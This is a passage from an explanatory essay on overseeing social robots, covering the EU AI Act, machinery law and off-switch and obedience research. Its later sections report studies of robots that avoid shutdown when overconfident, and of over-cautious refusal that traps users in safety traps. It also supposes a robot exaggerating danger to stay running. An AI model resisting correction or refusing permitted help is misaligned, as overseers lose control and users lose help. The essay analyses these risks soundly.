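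Spreading out the times when robots need a person can also reduce clashes. Sakai and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others in which a model guides when the operator steps in. If the operator was busy next door, Robin could ask Abe another question about football before bringing up his tablets. This would probably go unnoticed once or twice, but if it happened every day, what Abe talked about would depend on how busy the operator was.

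### Which costs fall as robots improve

Better software can reduce the 1.9 seconds Robin needs to answer by itself, and a more capable robot will need help less often. If Robin could run without help for ten minutes instead of one, with interactions still taking 15 seconds, the estimate would rise from five robots to 41.

But the interactions may not stay that short. A person would be left with the cases the robot couldn't handle, and she would have missed the ten minutes of conversation before each one. If she needed a minute for each, the estimate would be 11 robots. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about instructions. They imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time if somebody describes its surroundings and task in formal logic. Writing the description might take so much effort that the robot would need more attention than a simpler one.

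Crandall and colleagues found that people needed time to catch up when they returned to a robot, and its performance could keep falling in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, because mouse clicks showed when an operator selected a drone but not when she understood what was happening to it. A faster robot wouldn't shorten the three seconds a person takes to approve an action, so approval would take up a larger share of the wait. It accounts for 61% of the 4.9 seconds in the earlier example, and would account for 77% if the software needed only 0.9 seconds.

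A good summary can help the overseer understand a situation sooner, as it did at the aquarium. But if Robin misheard Abe, the summary would contain the same mistake, and checking it against the recording at normal speed would take the overseer as long as Abe took to speak.

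## What does the law ask of overseers, and can people do it?

The law will soon require human overseers for some robots. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

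The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the provision, lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
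- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

If these duties applied to the robot Robin, Abe's son Bob would need to know that it can confuse two white tablets, and notice when it does. He would have to remember that months of correct doses may have made him careless. He would also need to be able to understand Robin's message about the midday dose, reject its choice, and stop its arm without making it drop a cup of tea.

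The provider has to give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The oversight must suit the risks, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. This puts into law the idea that more autonomy calls for more human involvement. The provider can build some measures into the robot, such as a stop button, and leave others, such as a rota that ensures somebody is watching, to the deployer, the organisation that uses the robot. A care home can assign the job of overseeing the robot to a nurse. In Abe's house, nobody has assigned it, and Bob does it because he is Abe's son.

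Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance by features such as their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A robot that recognised visitors in a care home's entrance hall might come under this rule. If each checker misses one false match in four and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 16. But if they look at the same blurred photograph, they may well miss the same ones.

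### Which social robots are high-risk?

A robot can become high-risk through what people use it for or through its part in the safety of a regulated product.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes emotion recognition among the biometric systems in that annex. The maker of a companion robot like LOVOT, which adjusts its reactions to a person's expression and tone of voice, would have to consider whether it infers emotions or only responds to a smile. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, notes that the annex also lists uses in education and vocational training. Because the annex lists uses, a classroom robot's classification depends more on its task than on its being in a classroom.

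A system whose use is on the high-risk list can still be exempt, under certain conditions, if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document how it assessed that risk before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The other route depends on product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess whether the product complies, although this condition is more complicated for products that follow official standards.

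An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The draft guidelines give the example of a vision system that detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the robot. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn efficiently has a different purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

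By the same reasoning, the software that chooses Abe's songs is not a safety component, but the software that stops Robin's wheels when Abe steps in front of it is. The software that identifies his tablets is more like the gas appliance, because it is meant to help him but he could get the wrong dose if it fails. The July amendment states that software intended solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function, but it keeps the separate test of what happens if the software fails.

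The European Commission would also count harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to do ordinary tasks, but it would not count inconvenience. So if a supplier's update makes Robin curt, Abe's disappointment is unlikely to make Robin's language model a safety component, although an overseer might care more about that disappointment than about many mechanical faults.

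The condition about outside assessment is harder to apply. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product, but only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The draft guidelines still treat an AI safety component in such a product as high-risk, so a company can't change its robot's class by choosing a different procedure. Under the amendment, the high-risk class does not by itself require an outside assessor where product law offers the choice.

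A robot sold for the home may avoid this route. Robin would normally count as machinery because it is a powered assembly with moving parts. But the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. According to the draft guidelines, the radio rules allow a manufacturer to assess the safety of its own product without using official standards. If Robin counts as a household appliance, it may therefore not meet the second condition for being high-risk. The same arm could face stricter rules handing out tablets in a care home, with nurses nearby, than it does in Abe's kitchen.

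That result isn't certain. The exclusion was easier to apply when household appliances were mostly simple machines like washing machines, and a court might not consider a robot that gives out medicine a household appliance. Annex I also lists a separate law for medical devices. If handing out tablets made Robin a medical device that needed outside assessment, its tablet-dispensing software could be high-risk.

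The following classifications are likely rather than settled:

| Robot or function | Likely class | Where the oversight duties come from |
|---|---|---|
| Companion robot that infers emotions | High-risk, unless the exception applies | Article 14, from 2 December 2027 |
| Classroom robot used for a task listed in Annex III | High-risk, unless the exception applies | Article 14, from 2 December 2027 |
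| AI safety component in a toy that needs outside assessment | High-risk | Article 14, from 2 August 2028 |
| Learning software that keeps a care-home robot from hitting people | High-risk | Machinery rules, which must match the Act by 2 August 2028 |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | Not high-risk | None under Article 14 |
| Home robot that counts as a household appliance | Probably not high-risk, unless its use is listed | None under Article 14 |

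The Commission published the guidelines as a non-binding draft in May 2026, before the amendment. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Later dates and older robots

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. It said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

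A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a robot model before the relevant date can also go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launched an emotion-reading companion in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032 with no duty under Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

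The concession is hard to apply to robots that learn. Robin's stored counts could change every day while its design stayed the same. The recital explaining the concession refers to the design of a "type and model", which suggests that what one robot learns in one house would not end the concession. Installing a supplier's new language model in every robot overnight looks much more like a change of design.

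The same amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. AI systems in machinery can still be high-risk, but Article 14 no longer applies to them directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The overseer's job should therefore end up similar for a robot toy and a robot porter, although different laws will govern them.

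### Machines that change after sale

The machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before the Act's requirements for products, and it covers what the European Union calls "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling a machine with such behaviour, the manufacturer has to assess the dangers that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. This partly addresses the responsibility gap in law, because a company can't defend itself merely by saying that the robot learned the behaviour later.

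The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. If Robin were machinery, it could learn which songs Abe likes, but it could not learn to drive faster when he seems impatient if the extra speed might hurt him.

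The regulation prescribes its strictest assessment procedures for learning software that performs a safety function. It does not define "self-evolving", however, so a manufacturer might argue that the term excludes a neural network that learned to recognise people before delivery and has not changed since. Such a network would still face some scrutiny, because devices that detect people are on a second list of products with special assessment procedures.

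Manufacturers must enable two kinds of record. The first logs interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and covers five years from each installation. The second covers the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines. The machine must keep these data for a year, much longer than a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries might keep them. Both records exist only to prove to a national authority that the machine conforms to the regulation. Bob would have no right under this rule to read them, and they would not cover an exercise reminder that Robin had learned to give at the wrong hour, because no safety system made that decision.

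Some of the requirements suit social robots well. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people adequately through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement. It must also communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand. For Robin, this might mean saying "I'm going to pass behind you to fetch your glasses" before it moves. An overseer in the room would then learn of a bad plan in time to stop it.

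### How well can people do the job?

Article 14 obliges a company to make oversight possible. Whether a person can then do it depends on their attention and judgement, and much of the evidence on this comes from experiments that had other purposes.

Noticing a problem may be the hardest part of oversight. The supervisors in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation often missed problems, although they had nothing else to do. Bob's attention is divided, since he has a job and gets Robin's messages on his phone. A gradual change, like the iCub robot's adaptation, may be even harder to notice. Neither experiment tested long-term supervision in a home, where an overseer would know the robot better but watch it far less closely.

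The European Union's machinery rules account for the limits of attention in a way that Article 14 does not. They require designers to consider ergonomic principles, which include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is a problem for any company that wants to rely on an overseer to catch rare mistakes, because the rarer the mistakes are, the longer the overseer has to concentrate to catch one.

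Suppose Robin proposes four tablets a day for Bob to approve and picks the wrong one once in 1,000 times. Over a year Bob receives 1,460 proposals, of which one or two are wrong on average. If he approves all of them without looking, he will be right 99.9% of the time. There is a 23% chance that the year will pass without a mistake, and then neither Bob nor the company could tell from the results whether he had been checking.

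The Act addresses this danger as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law borrows the concept from outside law and divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Bob could know all about automation bias and still tap "accept" during a meeting because the last 600 proposals were correct.

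People also make the opposite mistake, which Article 14 does not mention. The student who supervised the robot in the Plymouth schools rejected some valid proposals, perhaps because she had seen plenty of bad ones and cancelling one had almost no downside. If so, a company can't assume that overseers will generally trust its robot too much or too little. It would have to measure how often they accept wrong proposals and reject right ones when they supervise that robot.

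An overseer who is paying full attention can still fail to interpret the robot's output correctly. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a speaker named Walter notes that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. If Robin gives only a 97% confidence score for a tablet, Bob has nothing to check that score against.

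An overseer needs time as well as authority to override a decision. The aquarium operator in Osaka sometimes reached the second booth too late to recommend a souvenir. If her job had been to prevent bad remarks, she would have missed anything a robot said before she arrived. The right to reverse an output is also of little use once Abe has heard the sentence or swallowed the tablet.

Stopping the robot is the easiest of the abilities to provide, and engineers have long experience with it, but the machinery regulation describes emergency stop devices as a backup to other safety measures, not a substitute for them. The button also has to be near someone who will press it, and in Abe's house the person nearby is usually Abe, who may not realise that anything is wrong.

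### Two objections to relying on overseers

If people often can't do what Article 14 expects, the requirement could make matters worse by making an unsafe robot seem under control. A hospital might reject a robot that nobody can check, then buy the same robot once a nurse is named as its overseer, because her presence makes the purchase easier to defend even though it doesn't make the robot safer. Walter, the speaker quoted by IAPP, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

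Defenders of the requirement can reply that Article 14 calls for effective oversight, so a name on a form would not satisfy it. They can add that oversight deals especially with the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. They are right about the text, but the job is difficult because the remaining risks are the ones engineers could not remove by design, and there is little reason to expect a tired nurse to handle them more easily.

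The objection is stronger for some robots than for others. If a robot would be acceptable even with an overseer who missed every error, adding an overseer can only help, apart from the expense. A robot that plays songs and stops by itself when it touches something may well be acceptable on those terms. If a company argues that its robot is acceptable because somebody will catch the robot's errors, it should give the buyer evidence of how many errors people catch.

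Another objection is that the nearest person may take the blame for a failure that was beyond their control. Suppose Robin's camera misreads a label and Bob approves the tablet from a one-line message. The company's log records that Bob accepted it at 12:02, but not that the message had no photograph or that it was the ninth that morning. Anyone who investigates from the log alone will conclude that Bob made a mistake, and may not consider the designers whose choices made it likely.

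The evidence on blame only partly supports this worry. Participants in Furlough and colleagues' study usually blamed an autonomous robot rather than the worker monitoring it, so the public may be fairly lenient towards overseers. But the participants had nothing at stake, whereas an employer or insurer has more to gain from a signed approval. The danger is probably greatest where overseers must give approval, because they then look like the person who decided.

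A company could reduce it by logging what the overseer saw as well as what he pressed. If the record included the message, how long it was on his screen and how many others were waiting, an investigator could judge whether a careful person would have caught the mistake. The company could also use the record to find out, before anybody came to harm, that its messages were too short.

### Making the job possible

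Training is the usual answer to poor oversight. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support that understanding, but the European Union no longer expects them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training can teach Bob which tablets Robin confuses, but it is less likely to keep him attentive through 700 correct proposals in a row.

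Inserting test cases addresses the attention problem more directly. Once a week, Robin could send Bob a deliberately wrong proposal, then tell him whether he caught it. Under the earlier assumptions, this would raise the share of wrong proposals from 0.1% to about 3.5%, giving Bob more reason to look. The company could also use the tests to measure his performance. If he caught 39 of the 52 tests in a year, it could estimate that he catches between about 62% and 85% of such mistakes. It could learn almost nothing about this rate from his ordinary record.

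The robot would have to block the handover whenever Bob approved a test, or the test would itself cause the harm. The false proposals would also have to resemble Robin's real mistakes. If they always showed a bright red pill, Bob would learn to look for red pills. Only a long trial could show whether tests would keep a relative attentive for years or annoy him until he switched them off.

Fewer interruptions would also help, if the ones that remain are worth answering. In the earlier illustration of a robot that asks for help when it is unsure of a tablet, about 7% of its questions concerned a real mistake when the limit was 90%, and 2% when it was 99%. With the stricter limit, Bob catches one more wrong tablet in 1,000 handovers if he considers every question properly. If the 161 extra questions make him careless, he could easily catch fewer than he would with the 90% limit.

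A designer can improve this balance by changing the source of evidence rather than the limit. Robin might weigh the tablet or compare it with the pharmacy's photograph, and ask Bob only when the two checks disagreed. A locked dispenser could remove Bob's part in the decision altogether. Because an overseer's attention is limited, a company should not rely on it where a lock would solve the problem.

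Institutional review asks whether the whole arrangement works rather than whether Bob was careful. Somebody other than Bob and the robot's maker would collect test results, complaints and near misses from many houses. If a quarter of overseers accepted the same wrong tablet, the reviewer could require a different display instead of a sterner warning. The Act provides some basis for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

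The July amendment also allowed wider testing of high-risk products in real conditions before sale, with safeguards. For machinery, EU countries may allow such tests to check conformity with a group of requirements, including Article 14. A regulator could use them to find out whether nurses or relatives notice a robot's mistakes, not just whether the robot has a stop button. Such tests would be the best answer to the complaint that oversight exists only on paper, but the amendment doesn't require any country to run them.

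### Remote supervisors in the home

Companies can employ trained remote overseers, so that oversight doesn't depend on a busy son. But this creates a privacy problem, because an overseer has to see into Abe's home to supervise Robin properly.

The European Union's machinery regulation shows the conflict unusually clearly. Where relevant, a mobile machine that works autonomously must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. This information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement in its working area, and warn the supervisor about dangers. Robin's working area includes Abe's bedroom and possibly his bathroom, whereas a warehouse machine's is an aisle between shelves.

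The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following orders. The supervisor's powers fit an overseer but not an operator who chooses the robot's words or steers its arm. Expper has used people in both roles for its hospital robot. An operator hears and answers the patient, which is more intrusive than watching a machine cross a room.

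A hospital patient expects strangers to come and go, and can usually ask a nurse about who is connected to the robot. At home, Abe may have forgotten that anyone can connect, and his visitors may never have known. The AI Act leaves EU law on data protection, privacy and confidential communications in force, so a company can't treat its oversight duties as general permission to watch, and it still has to justify what it collects.

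Much of the intrusion depends on design choices. A supervisor who has to keep Robin from hitting furniture needs a floor plan with moving outlines, not sound or a recognisable face. A pharmacist who checks a tablet needs one close photograph. Robin could announce who is connecting, show a light until they leave, and keep a list of connections for Bob to read. It could also ask Abe first, except in an emergency, but this wouldn't protect him much unless the company defined emergencies narrowly.

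These measures can reduce safety. Outlines on a floor plan would not show that Abe was grimacing in pain, and a supervisor who had to wait for his permission might intervene too late. Under the machinery regulation, the supervisor may use the remote controls only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device. If Abe covers the camera to get dressed and no other sensor shows the room, the supervisor loses the power to stop the robot.

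## When should the robot act, ask, obey or refuse?

A supervisor who is asleep, at work or cut off from the camera can't guide Robin, so the robot needs a way to decide when to act alone and when to wait for a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a simple version of this choice. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The robot aims to maximise value for the person but does not know U exactly.

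The robot has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the person what it intends to do and waiting for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Someone who judges perfectly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth the larger of U and 0, averaged over everything the robot thinks U might be:

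value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average, or expected value. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off.

Suppose Abe's midday tablet is oval today instead of round. Robin estimates a 70% chance that it is a new brand of the right medicine, which would be worth 10 to Abe, and a 30% chance that it is the wrong medicine, which would be worth −20. Handing it over is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robin asks Bob, and Bob always recognises the right medicine, Abe gets the tablet only when it is right, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

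Bob's answer is valuable only because it depends on which tablet it is. If he decided by tossing a coin, deferring to him would be worth 0.5, halfway between acting and doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with lightning, which could also switch a robot off, but the robot would learn nothing from it about what people want.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

If Bob gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever tablet it is, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. Acting is worth 1, so Robin does better by deferring as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If waiting lowers the value of deferring by 2, perhaps because Abe should take the tablet with his lunch, the limit falls to 4/13, or about 0.31.

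The limit also depends on how sure Robin is:

| Robin's estimate that the tablet is right | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Bob's error rate must be below | The same, if waiting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | 31% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Deferring is never better |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Deferring is never better |

Robin therefore has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain, as Bob becomes less reliable and as delay becomes more harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The researchers add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, so Abe's shaky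 hands are no reason to ignore what he wants.

A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. But automation bias can lead people to miss the rare dangerous case. If Bob approves everything without looking, deferring is worth the same as acting, minus whatever is lost by waiting.

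### A robot that is certain and wrong

The main objection to letting a robot decide this way is that its own estimates may be wrong, so it may stop asking when a person could help most. Suppose Robin is 99% sure that each unfamiliar tablet is the right one, but only 70% of them are. Bob errs 5% of the time. Robin calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it hands over the tablet without asking him. Acting is actually worth 1 and deferring 6.35.

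*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors like this remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Overconfidence could also make Robin underestimate Bob's reliability. If Bob correctly rejects 30 of 100 tablets, but Robin expects only one of the 100 to be wrong, it will count at least 29 of his rejections as mistakes. It would then have even less reason to ask him next time.

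Other work questions whether uncertainty is enough to make a robot defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a robot might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not be certain that it would learn their actual ones. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows, and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being shut down. For example, Robin may have read a delivery note about the new brand that Bob hasn't read. Bob could reason perfectly from what he knows and still stop Robin from giving the right tablet.

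Carey suggests studying robots that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the system works correctly. For Robin, this might mean a stop button that cuts power to the wheels whatever the software has calculated, and a rule that every unfamiliar tablet needs approval. When Robin's 99% confidence is accurate, asking Bob loses about 0.3 on average, and when the true figure is 70%, asking gains 5.35. The rule is therefore worth having if more than about 5% of Robin's confident estimates are wrong in this way. If the delay from each question loses another 2, the threshold rises to about 41%.

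### Following an order or serving its purpose

People also give robots orders, but an order may not match what the person wants. Abe might ask for channel 4 when the football he wants to watch is on channel 5. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot whose user knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she values different features of a result, then picks the action she would probably like best.

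Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra value it produces, on average, compared with obeying. A robot that always obeys has no such advantage, so it can gain one only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

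The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked such features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, but it eventually gained the full advantage over always obeying.

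Suppose Robin's model of Abe's taste in pizza includes only size, with either a positive or a negative weight. The best pizza in this model is always the largest or the smallest. If Abe orders a medium because that is what he can finish, Robin will treat his order as a mistake however often he repeats it.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect this. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulation) and fits its model to each one separately. It then checks whether the fitted model would choose the action the person ordered. If the model often fails this easy test, it probably lacks an important feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that used the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

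They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. This advice is sensible for low-stakes orders such as pizza, but it rests on proofs and simulations rather than trials with people, and obedience is not always the cautious choice. If one of Abe's first ten orders was for a second dose of his heart medicine, Robin would need a reason to refuse that didn't depend on knowing his tastes.

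### Grounds for refusal

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order has to meet before a robot accepts it:

- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
- **Social role:** its relationship with the speaker obliges it to do it.
- **Permissibility:** doing it would not violate a norm, such as a rule against causing harm.

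Knowing which condition failed helps the person decide what to do next. If Robin is busy, Abe can ask again in five minutes. If it can't lift the shopping, he needs someone else to do it, and if it refuses him a second dose, he may need to ring his doctor.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their system on NAO, the small humanoid used in the Plymouth schools. The robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When it was at the edge of a surface, the person ordered it to walk forward. It checked its sonar, found nothing ahead to stand on, and refused, giving that reason. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when ordered again. In other demonstrations, it refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from someone without the necessary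 authority.

The robot believed the promise without checking it, which was reasonable when only the robot could fall. If Abe said that his doctor had approved a second tablet, believing him without checking would be reckless. Robin should accept that exception only after checking with the doctor or pharmacist. Briggs and Scheutz describe their work as initial, and part of the program that generates explanations was written by hand for particular cases.

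A robot can also refuse in order to protect the quality of the work. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps its user lay red and black tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack. This saves effort unless the user has decided to change the pattern. Since nobody is in danger, the user should be able to overrule such a refusal at once.

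### Learning from guide dogs

A guide dog will refuse to lead its handler in front of a car, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. According to *See Spot Guide* (2024), this happens when the dog understands something about the surroundings that the handler does not. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), Mirsky argues that robots working with people need a similar ability and describes five steps that lead to it.

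Suppose Abe asks for his coat on a winter evening. Robin begins with its standing objective, to keep him safe, and identifies his immediate objective, to get the coat. It then infers his plan, perhaps to walk to the shop for milk, and checks whether the plan is consistent with both objectives. Fetching the coat is harmless, but the steps outside are icy. Finally, in mediation, Robin looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It might mention the ice or offer to order the milk.

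Robin may have guessed wrong, since Abe might just be cold. In that case, fetching the coat and mentioning the ice would do little harm, but withholding the coat would be infuriating. The less certain a robot is about someone's plan, the milder its response should be.

*Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025) notes that a guide dog can't explain in detail why it stopped. A robot can, so Robin can tell Abe about the ice and let him look for himself.

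Mirsky argues that researchers developing robots that can disobey should begin with ones that fully share their users' objectives, define clearly where the robots may act by themselves, and leave ultimate control with human designers. Disobedience has advanced furthest in navigation, which has clear goals and rules. Mirsky considers it riskier in education and mental health, where many social robots work, because rules are less clear and feedback may come late. People can also exploit a robot's ability to disobey, for example by persuading it to ignore its own safeguards.

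A robot can correctly refuse harmful instructions and still leave its user unable to reach a goal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who either carries them out or stays put. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action, but gets nothing for reaching the goal.

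If a safe route to the goal exists, the best strategies for both players lead there. Otherwise they are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation of the same kind. Suppose Abe wants to visit a café, but every route has steps he can't manage. Robin could refuse one route after another, gaining a point each time, while Abe never leaves the house. A company that measured only the falls Robin prevented would think Robin was doing very well, although Abe still needs someone to arrange a taxi or a ramp.

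Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower always recognises danger and that the surroundings don't change. A real robot has to estimate risk, and may become too cautious. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compares training methods in a simulation where a robot can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Blocking the option to comply when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, but methods designed for safety also made the robots more likely to be too cautious.

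People who rated written scenarios found a robot's refusals most trustworthy when it offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a crate that was too heavy to lift. Trust in the simulation follows a formula that Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted to these ratings, so it can't show how Abe would feel after a month of polite refusals.

### When Abe and Bob disagree

The off-switch game includes only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding a second to future work. In Abe's house, the person Robin serves and the person who oversees Robin may want different things. A ranking of values can determine what Robin does about the pizza, but someone still has to decide whose orders can change that decision.

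Bob may be careful and well informed and still be a poor judge of what Abe wants. Suppose he never makes a mistake by his own standards, but disagrees with his father about four suppers in ten. From Abe's point of view, Bob has an error rate of 40%. With the values from the tablet example, asking Bob is worth 7 − 13 × 0.4 = 1.8 to Abe. If Abe misjudges his own interests 10% of the time, asking Abe is worth 5.7. A robot that defers to a person should therefore defer to the right one, who for most suppers is Abe.

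Briggs and Scheutz assign authority by role. A supervisor can set ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set reserved ones. This would stop a visitor from changing Abe's medicine schedule. It would not settle an argument about pizza if Abe and Bob were both supervisors, because the published rules would give Robin an obligation to each of them without ranking one above the other. Making Bob the only administrator would settle it, but would also let him decide anything on the reserved list, so a longer list would give him more control.

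Dividing authority by subject would be fairer. Abe could decide about food, television and visitors, and his doctor about doses. Bob could decide matters that Abe has handed over to him or that the law authorises him to decide. If Abe has dementia, he may be able to choose his supper but not tell whether he has already taken a tablet, so a general label such as "unreliable user" could deny him decisions he can still make.

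Orders to stop need separate treatment. Either man should be able to halt Robin's arm immediately, because a pause usually does less harm than an unwanted movement. Shutting Robin down for a week is different, since Abe would miss his reminders. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. It also proposes that a robot should not try to prevent such requests in the circumstances the paper specifies. Robin could tell Bob which reminders Abe would miss, but should not exaggerate the danger to keep itself running.

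### The user's own autonomy

Human autonomy means governing one's own life. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, argues that a robot's autonomy does not always reduce its user's. He imagines Sally, who can't move around by herself and wants a cup of tea while she reads a novel. If she had to steer a robot by remote control, she would control its every movement but have no time to read. A robot that finds its own way lets her keep reading, which gives her more control over her afternoon even though she has less control over the robot's route.

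Formosa identifies three ways social robots can support human autonomy. They can help people pursue more of the things they value, as Sally's robot does. They can strengthen the skills and attitudes people need to run their own lives, such as trust in their own abilities. And they can help people make choices that are more truly their own, for instance by giving them relevant information or prompting them to think again.

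He also identifies five kinds of harm. A robot can take over important choices, weaken people's skills through lack of use, and make their choices less authentic through manipulation or surveillance. It can make them dependent on a company whose next update might break the robot. It can also treat them with disrespect, for example by exploiting a low mood to sell them something. The same function may help or harm depending on what it replaces. Abe may be glad of the extra time if Robin chooses his socks, but he loses control over something important if Robin decides which of his friends' calls to put through.

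It can be hard to tell support from interference. Formosa, for example, suggests that a robot might detect that its user is overcome by emotion and delay a command with serious consequences until the user has calmed down. This could stop Abe from cancelling his home care in a temper. But he might be angry because the care is bad, and software that analyses his face can't determine whether his anger is justified. Letting him end the delay himself would respect his judgement more than making him wait.

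According to Formosa, people need some freedom from "excessive oversight" to be autonomous. That oversight usually comes from other people. Suppose Robin has been ordering whatever Abe asks for, and the company adds a feature that sends each order to Abe's son Bob for approval. This increases human control over the robot but reduces Abe's, because he now needs Bob's permission to order supper, even if Bob always gives it.

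Bob can reduce Abe's control even if he has no power to intervene. Formosa observes that people who feel watched may censor themselves and act less authentically. He is mainly concerned about companies that collect personal data, but a son reading the log could have the same effect. Abe might stop ordering pizza to avoid a conversation about it, and the log would contain no refusals by the robot.

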